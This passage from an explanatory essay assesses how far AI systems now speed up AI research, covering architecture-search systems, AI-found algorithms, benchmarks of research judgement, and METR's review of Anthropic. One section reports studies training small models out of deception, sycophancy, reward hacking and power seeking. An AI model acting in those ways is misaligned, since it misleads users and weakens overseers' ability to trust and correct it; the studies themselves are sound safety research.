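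Together, the specialized checks and notes seem to help. With the same language model and 120 attempts, ASI-Arch produced a usable design 37.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose version of the loop. ASI-Arch's best design cut the loss by 6.4% and OpenEvolve's by 0.9%. The comparison does not separate the effects of the notes, the checks and the debugging agent.

### How far the result carries

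ASI-Arch's tests on small models only loosely predicted which designs would do best in larger ones. Of the 105 best designs, the one with the highest benchmark score at 20 million weights ranked in the lower half at 340 million. The design that came first at 340 million had been only slightly better than Gated DeltaNet at the smaller size. The small tests were useful for removing bad designs but much less useful for ranking good ones. The 1,200 designs that never got a second test may well include some better than the winner.

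The largest increase in scale, from the final test models to commercial ones, has yet to be tested. Commercial models can have hundreds of times as many weights, and even small ones often train on trillions of tokens. To decide whether to adopt one of these designs, a lab would need to test it at several larger scales, each much more expensive than the last.

All the designs also come from one family. Xu and colleagues tried to show that the lessons apply more widely by having the system turn its 105 best designs into rules and apply them to three other efficient architectures. The average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, a close relative of DeltaNet, by 0.35 for Mamba2 and by 0.14 for HGRN2. The improved GLA reached 47.60%, just short of the unmodified Mamba2 at 47.84%, so GLA may have gained partly because it started further behind. These results don't show that the rules would improve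 a standard transformer, the design most labs use.

The near-linear rise in discoveries with compute may also overstate progress, because the graph counts every design that passes a fixed threshold. Once a search has found a good family of designs, it can keep producing variants that pass without being much better. Some of the 105 designs are so similar that they share a name, and 78% of those found after experiment 900 descended directly from earlier designs.

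The best score can behave quite differently from the count. In one shorter rerun, the best score stayed the same from the 20th result to the 100th, then jumped before the 120th. A lab mostly cares about its best design, so a graph of the best verified gain against compute would be more useful than a count.

No independent team seems to have repeated the full search. Xu and colleagues ran the shortened version twice and got similar curves, which suggests the first run was not a fluke, but they used the same code and evaluator. Since they published the code and all 105 designs, outsiders could retrain the top few at a modest cost. Retraining them would be a more valuable check than another search, because the main doubt is whether the designs are really better.

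### ASI-Evolve adds data and learning rules

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) extends the same approach to two other parts of the designer's job. It also reports the architecture search, but this is the same run of 1,773 experiments, not a second success. The two papers give identical scores for the final five designs but different amounts of training text, 15 billion tokens in one and 100 billion in the other.

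In the new work on data, the system wrote rules for cleaning a large collection of web text. For each category of text, it looked at samples, proposed rules, applied them to 500 documents, and had a language model rate 50 of the results. Models with 3 billion weights averaged 44.13 over 18 benchmarks when trained on the cleaned text, compared with 40.17 when trained on the original. The best human-prepared collection in the comparison scored 42.42.

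Nearly 90% of that gain came from four multiple-choice tests, two of them medical. The model trained on the original text had scored close to chance on those four. The new model may have learned more facts from the cleaned text, or it may mainly have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, which small models often struggle with. Scores on most of the other tests barely changed or fell slightly. The cleaning rules were sensible but ordinary. They removed web-page debris and duplicates, tidied the formatting, and protected useful technical content. Machines seem to have helped here because the work is tedious and there is a lot of it.

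The work on learning rules is closer to invention. The baseline was GRPO, a popular method for training models to reason. In GRPO, a model answers the same problem several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Over 300 rounds, the system found 10 variants that beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion weights, and 3 of them also gave clear improvements at 14 billion. One variant compares each answer with every other answer in the group instead of with the average.

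The best variant raised accuracy on OlympiadBench, a large set of competition problems, from 45.92% to 50.96%. It gained 11.67 points on the 2024 AIME, a well-known American mathematics competition, but that exam has only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to three or four of them. Still, these algorithms are short and readable, and they still worked on a model more than three times as large. Of the group's results, they are probably the best evidence that a machine can improve how AI systems learn. The system again started from human work, in this case ten papers published after GRPO.

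### New algorithms from OpenAI

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by its models, including faster algorithms for two of the most heavily studied problems in computing. These results make it hard to believe that language models can only recombine what people have written, even though ASI-Arch's low share of original ideas might suggest it.

The Fourier transform converts a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies it contains. Doing this directly for n samples takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million samples, that is around 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

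Computers also use the Fourier transform to multiply large numbers. At school, people multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik (2026) explains a faster method, which treats the digits of each number as a signal. A computer transforms both signals, multiplies them position by position, transforms the result back and carries the tens. The method's speed therefore depends heavily on how fast the computer can do the Fourier transform.

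Many experts thought that n log n was the best possible running time for multiplication. OpenAI's models found slightly faster methods for both multiplication and the Fourier transform. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time as n (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a million samples, that exponent saves about one step in three trillion, and the new method's overhead is far larger than this saving. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) says that, in a "VERY theoretical sense", the fast Fourier transform (FFT) is no longer the fastest method.

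On November 24 OpenAI published a much stronger result, that the minimum number of operations for the Fourier transform is about n times the square root of log n in a standard model that counts only additions of weighted values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the proof gives a method this fast, apart from very small extra factors, and shows that no method of this type can be substantially faster. Nobody had previously proved such a lower limit without restricting the methods allowed. OpenAI also published a computer-checkable version of the proof, which an outside blogger rebuilt and rechecked within a day.

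These algorithmic ideas are original in the ordinary sense, since people had worked on the Fourier transform for decades without finding them. To prove the lower limit, OpenAI's models also used a new way of measuring matrices that they had developed for a companion result on matrix multiplication. Other proofs in the October release were original too. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on one of the problems, told Aaronson that the AI's solution "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a method of encoding information).

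This is fair evidence for machine-led design in that it suggests machines can generate ideas people have missed, but it is much weaker evidence that they can select the good ones. People had already stated these problems precisely, and a proof checker can verify a finished proof without any experiments. No comparable check exists for a new architecture, which can look excellent at one model size and mediocre at the next.

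### Why a better bound need not give a better AI system

A bound of this kind describes how the number of steps grows as the input gets very large. It leaves out any fixed multiplier, which can be enormous. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it would take fewer steps than the alternatives only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever have. Vitalik thinks that most, but not all, of the recent AI-discovered algorithms are galactic.

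Faster matrix multiplication would matter most for AI, because neural networks spend most of their computing time on it. The simple method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. OpenAI's models found a method whose number of steps grows roughly as n^2.25, and then proved that no method can have a lower exponent. For n = 10,000, the formulas give a trillion steps for the simple method and a billion for the new one, which looks like a thousandfold saving.

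If the new method had a multiplier of a trillion (an invented figure), it would beat the simple method only when n is above 10^16. A matrix that size has 10^32 entries, far more than all the world's computers could store. The matrices in language models usually have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

Step counts also leave out much of what makes real programs slow. Maier notes that the model behind the November result doesn't count moving data or reading memory, which take up most of the time in practical Fourier transforms. It also allows numbers so large or so sensitive to error that a real computer might handle them badly. Even without these problems, the saving for a million samples would be at most a factor of four or five. By contrast, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a multiplication for a particular chip, and the resulting faster kernel helped immediately.

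A faster exact algorithm also produces the same answers as the old one. If somebody found a practical version, a model trained with it would learn the same things sooner or at a lower cost. The algorithm would be a compute multiplier, possibly a large one, but not a better architecture or learning rule.

Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas behind them. In AI, that would mean turning one of the proofs into code that runs faster on a real chip. Such code may be very hard to find, but an evaluator like AlphaEvolve's could easily test it by timing it.

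## Tests of whether machines can tell good research ideas from bad

Most design ideas are harder to test than faster code. When each test means training a model, a lab can try only a small share of the ideas a machine could generate. As ideas become easier to generate, that share shrinks, and choosing the right ones to test matters more.

### What a judge is worth

Suppose one idea in 100 works and each test takes 1,000 GPU-hours. A lab that picks ideas at random needs an average of 100 tests, or 100,000 GPU-hours, for each success. If a judge triples the share of good ideas among those tested, the lab needs about 33 tests, or 33,000 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the cost of one success falls from $250,000 to about $83,000.

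A judge can make many mistakes and still achieve this. Of 1,000 such ideas, 10 work. If the judge approves 6 of those 10 and 194 of the other 990, the lab tests 200 ideas and 6 succeed, or 3 in 100. Rejecting the other 4 good ideas is a serious loss if people spent months on them, but a minor one if a machine can quickly write another 1,000.

To properly test a machine that judges research ideas, researchers would have to run experiments on the ideas it rejected as well as the ones it approved. This is expensive, so many studies compare the machine's judgments with expert opinion instead.

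### Machine ideas before and after the experiments

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language technology researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research idea, and a language model wrote ideas on the same topics. Software rewrote all the ideas in a similar style to hide who had written them, and reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10.

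| Average score | Human ideas | Machine ideas, picked by a machine | Machine ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's ideas seemed more novel, and they did best overall when a person had picked them. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct.

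In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out the ideas. Each expert got a human or machine idea at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a four-page paper. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the machine ideas than for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The machine ideas no longer led, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

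With only 43 projects, that reversal is much less certain than the drop. The model was also far weaker than those of late 2026, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. But the experts had evidently overrated the machine ideas on paper, and reviewers could overrate newer models' ideas in the same way. The same problem could affect a system like ASI-Arch, in which a language model's rating makes up a third of each design's score.

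The AI Scientist, which its developers described in Nature in March 2026, automates every step of producing a paper. It builds a collection of research directions, writes and runs the code, plots the results, and writes and reviews the manuscript. So far it works only on research that a computer can carry out. The developers submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers in Canada and Britain, calls that manuscript the first fully AI-generated paper to pass rigorous human peer review.

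The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three average papers would have produced about two acceptances. None of the three met the main conference's standard. People had also picked them from a larger batch, so the system did not do all of the selection. Its developers list failures including naive or underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate references. The accepted paper shows that a machine can produce competent work from start to finish, but it is weak evidence of whether a machine can recognize an important idea.

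### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the judgement of AI models and 24 human experts by their results on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each participant described experiments and interpreted the outcomes. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill made little difference.

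Each attempt had 40 hours on one chip. If a model reached a given score in 20 hours and the expert needed 40, the model's compute multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The comparison was fairly strict on the models, because it set their average score across runs on each problem against the best score from at least two experts. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute, doubled about every 15 months, with no such acceleration. Much of the recent gain therefore came from reaching good results sooner.

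The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start.

Good judgement also includes predicting an experiment's result. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and making the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030.

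An AI labeller checked 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature and found no genuinely new component in them or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human submissions had none either, so the result doesn't show that people are more inventive. Forty hours on one chip may favour combining known methods.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out research taste. In a fully automated lab, better choice of experiments would make algorithmic progress self-sustaining over most of the model's plausible range. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would happen only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, because the problems they used are small and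 easy to score, and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving.

### Where automated researchers beat people

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Public benchmarks already measured all ten.

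Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work, propose a training method, describe it in a short paper and train the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result and rejected it if the model's general abilities had clearly declined. All the agents could see the scores and build on one another's code.

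The agents tried about 150 methods for most failures. The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, with the other failures in between. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best machine method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

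Anthropic says in its summary that the automated researchers closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers 20%. The comparison isn't decisive, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the machine figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. Two of the six human ideas for deception closed 51% and 68%, although one of them damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should build the benchmarks and refine the promising methods that machines find.

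They also ran a fairer test of whether human judgement helps. The agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both sets of runs ended with similar scores, so an experienced researcher's choice of starting point apparently added little with this kind of evaluator.

The agents didn't need unusual taste either, because they mostly tried many versions of a known approach and the evaluator picked the best. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed the same published approach. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes only about 75 GPU-hours, but the same search would have taken 150,000 if each method had needed 1,000.

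In a smaller experiment that is closer to successor design, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full alignment training. People had again chosen the ten behaviours and how to measure them.

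Anthropic had found a similar result in earlier work on a different measurable problem. Automated researchers recovered 97% of the performance gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct labels, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

### Where models do little better than chance

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs. Other researchers would match them an estimated 77% of the time.

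A model wrote all the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To select clear cases, the benchmark included a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on 53% of proposal pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

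With 92 pairs, 60% is only narrowly better than chance. Every other model that Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range that chance would explain, including two released after Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

Some of the errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, even though their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning.

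An accuracy of 60% would help little in the earlier example, even if it applied to which ideas work and not just to which ones people like. Suppose a lab draws two ideas at random and tests the one the judge prefers. If one in 100 ideas is good, a judge that is right 60% of the time raises the share of tested ideas that are good to about 1.2 in 100, and one that is right 77% of the time raises it to about 1.5. Tripling the share takes about six knockout rounds with the weaker judge and three with the better one. This assumes that mistakes are independent between rounds, but a model with a consistent bias would make the same mistake every time.

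Agreement with people is also a questionable standard. If safety researchers share a mistaken belief, a model that avoids the mistake will lose points. *TASTE* can therefore show that models can't yet stand in for these researchers' opinions, but not that models are worse at judging what works.

Other tests use what researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with work that appeared in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that work but did far worse at matching its concrete approaches. An excellent idea that nobody published would count against a model here too. In *TastyBench*, an early test from December 2025, models were poor at predicting how fast papers would gain citations, but its makers suspected that citations were a flawed measure.

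### Improving the training algorithm itself

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill closer to designing a successor. It gave agents ten research projects, each with a working training algorithm to improve. An agent had four hours on one chip and a quick, rough measure of progress. Its code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scored the result.

A score of 0 means a model with no useful information about the task, 0.1 means the project's original algorithm, and 1.0 means the best value the measure could possibly take. Above 0.1, the formula is:

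score = 0.1 + 0.9 × share of the remaining distance to the optimum

In one project, the algorithm removes weights from a trained language model and is judged by the model's perplexity afterward, which would be 1 if the model predicted every word with certainty. The original algorithm results in a perplexity of 53.4. Reducing that to 16.2 closes about 30% of the distance to 1 on a logarithmic scale, which suits this measure, so it earns a score of about 0.37.

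Six systems made a total of 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. The best system, based on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, closing about a sixth of the remaining distance. The top score of 1 may be impossible to reach, since no model can predict every word of ordinary text. The benchmark has no human score, so expert researchers might also score closer to 0.25 than to 1.

Of the attempts, 124 (43%) scored below 0.1, which is about what an agent would have scored by handing back the original code. Random variation between training runs probably explains some of the scores just below 0.1, but in many cases the agent had chosen a change that made the result worse.

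More than half of the submissions that changed anything adjusted settings or budgets and left the learning procedure alone. These submissions scored 0.126 on average, while those that changed the learning procedure scored 0.226. When agents did more reasoning, the share that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The extra reasoning may have improved scores in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of changing the learning procedure.

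### Does a measurable goal explain the difference?

The automated researchers' success and the *TASTE* scores seem to conflict, but the two studies asked for quite different things.

| | Automated alignment researchers | *TASTE* |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's task | Find a training method that works | Pick the proposal that researchers prefer |
| The standard | Benchmark scores | Expert opinion |
| Feedback before the final choice | A score after each trial | None |
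| The human comparison | Ideas that people could not revise | Agreement with other researchers |

An agent with a measurable goal can try all 150 methods instead of judging beforehand which is best. Differences between the two human comparisons also exaggerate the contrast. People could not learn from results in the study where they did worse than machines, and in the study where they did better, success was judged by other people's opinions.

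Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of a measurable goal by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests to replace the missing score, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real results poorly. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. Human experts didn't attempt this version, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

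But a measurable goal is not enough. The research problem that Owen and Bye set also had a measurable result, and the models still fell far short of the human technique. The agents in *AI4AI-Bench* had a rough measure to guide them and still often made the algorithm worse. The automated alignment researchers could also run a useful test in half an hour, and published methods already suggested a promising direction. Quick, reliable tests probably explain much of their success, so the same agents may not do as well on architectures that can only be judged after a large training run.

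Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for safety. They cite *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which argues that flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's errors go unnoticed when a task is hard to supervise.

Somebody also has to choose what to measure. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. On AI safety, frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that machines could take over the problems with a numerical answer and leave people more time to decide which numbers are worth raising. Human judgement could still be the bottleneck in such a lab, but researchers would spend much less time proposing methods.

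## What laboratories measure and what researchers report

Tests on small research problems can't show how much AI speeds up model development across a whole company. That takes data from inside the company, which outsiders rarely see. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, got an unusually close look at Anthropic.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen people there and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic offered the access and let the team use its models for free, but METR took no payment.

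The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

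The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see an unchanged pace apart from a single jump with the Mythos model. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress were now twice as fast as before, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

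METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic says in the report that it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

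The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders could have used to judge whether Anthropic is now short of ideas, tests or chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion is very important to the argument about human designers, but readers mostly have to trust METR on it.

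METR has some reasons to be careful with Anthropic. It acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. Anthropic also offered one team member a job during talks with the company. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration, and Anthropic's public estimate was lower.

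In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR could read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

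The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests were saturating. A model that already scores close to the maximum can't improve its score much, so a saturated test can hide a real acceleration.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

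If AI has doubled the pace of capability gains, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on compute multipliers, the ideas that make training more efficient. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth in capabilities. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to grow three times as fast as before to double the overall growth rate. If the multipliers used to contribute two-thirds, they have to grow 2.5 times as fast.

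Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter about equally for finding multipliers, so if compute for experiments does not also rise faster, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Ideas also get harder to find, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

| What speeds up | Cotra's rough estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gains | 2 times | METR's central judgement |
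| Discovery of compute multipliers | 2 to 3 times | Training compute did not speed up |
| Research labour, at first | 4 to 9 times | Experiments also need compute |
| Research labour, now | About 10 times | The easier ideas are gone |

A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days' work in one, which is worth more than having nine assistants. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models.

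If that is roughly right, Anthropic needed about ten times as much research labour to double its pace. In that case, human labour was a real constraint, because adding more of it helped, but other inputs also mattered a lot. Cotra had already assumed that experiments matter as much as labour, so the tenfold figure isn't separate evidence for this conclusion, though the staff's own estimate is, if it can be trusted.

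How much of the acceleration AI caused is also in dispute. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a lab also uses compute to test ideas before a large training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. In that case, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

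Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

For software progress to become 2.5 times as fast with no extra research compute, labour would have to rise about 5.3-fold. If research compute rose as much as labour, each would need to rise only 2.5-fold. The same benchmark gains could therefore come from a large speed-up in labour alone, or from a smaller one with many more chips.

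It is partly a matter of definition whether AI should get credit for chips that Anthropic added because AI had made its researchers faster. But the distinction between faster researchers and more chips matters for the bottleneck argument, because a lab that needs more chips to benefit from faster researchers cannot speed up much by automating the researchers alone.

### Why a share of code is not a share of design

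Anthropic's best-known internal figure is the share of code added to its shared codebase that Claude writes. That share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool in February 2025, and had risen to more than 80% by May 2026.

The 80% is a share of lines in production code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the true share may be higher because the counting method misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The company published these figures days after filing to go public, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, so it had a commercial reason to show how productive its models are.

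Even an accurate count would show who wrote the lines, not who had the idea. Suppose a researcher tells Claude to make every four attention heads share one key and one value. If Claude writes all 300 lines, the count attributes 100% of the code to AI, although the researcher chose the design. If Claude then suggests that eight heads share instead, that may be a useful idea, but it changes only one number in the code.

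Anthropic makes a similar distinction, saying that people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals. Choosing a method can be design work, so Claude's share of the design is probably well above zero, but that share can't be estimated from the code figure.

The amount of code merged is also a poor measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

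In July, METR (2026) published a calculation of what the eightfold increase might mean for productivity. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work can partly replace each other, one standard formula gives a productivity gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Other standard formulas also give more than 2. The calculation is the work of one researcher, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

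The estimated gain depends heavily on the assumption that each line is as useful and concise as before. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the engineers have in effect produced four times as much code, and the same formula gives a gain of 2. Some of the extra code may also do jobs that nobody would have bothered with otherwise. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

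### Measuring judgement from the inside

Anthropic has also tried to measure something closer to research taste. It found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to each of those points and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the researcher or the model had chosen better.

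Anthropic picked moments when a researcher went wrong and compared the researcher's choice with what models chose. The best model did better than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with those rates would make the better choice about 42% of the time. Nobody knows how common each kind is, so this is only an illustration. The improvement is more informative than either percentage, because each model faced the same moments. A model might still be useful as a second opinion if it could catch the researcher's mistakes without too often replacing a good decision with a worse one.

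The test doesn't cover the choice of what to investigate. It also uses one copy of Claude to judge another, although the low score on the second set suggests that the judge doesn't simply prefer Claude's answers. Anthropic says that people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

### Why asking the staff is not enough

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent thought Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the real gain to be somewhat lower.

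Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. The article describes such a gain as very unlikely.

People find this kind of question hard to answer. In May, METR (2026) called surveys "flawed but useful" because they are cheap and can cover questions that are hard to study any other way. In a separate review that month, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticized the survey's small sample and the wording and limited detail of its questions.

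METR (2026) ran into several problems when it tried to continue a controlled trial, which should be a more reliable method. Developers in such a trial do some tasks with AI and others without it, and researchers compare the times. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI may be the least willing to give it up, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

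Surveys therefore probably overestimate the speed-up, while recent trials probably underestimate it. Neither method measures whether the extra work leads to better models. A benchmark trend like METR's does measure whether models improve, but it doesn't establish what caused the improvement.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's results look quite different from Anthropic's. In October 2026, the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

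The two companies' code figures are compatible. If a researcher asks for a change and an AI writes every line, Anthropic's method credits all the lines to AI, and Google DeepMind's counts the change as one that needed a human. A lab could therefore have AI write 80% of its lines while 88% of its changes needed a human. Google DeepMind's figure is the better guide to how much people still direct the work, though it counts fixing a small bug as a contribution just as it counts choosing an architecture.

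The progress figures are harder to reconcile. Each company tracks its models' capabilities over time, but only Anthropic's trend has clearly become steeper. Anthropic may have benefited more from AI, the companies' indexes may use different tests, or Google DeepMind's acceleration may have started too recently to stand out from the trend. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers, so Anthropic's doubling may not be typical of the industry.

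In a Financial Times interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI systems that help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug later models. Some of this is design work, but people still take part, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

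This is compatible with a steady rise in the capability index. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could add a lot of research effort without making the index rise faster. Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with a faster release schedule, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

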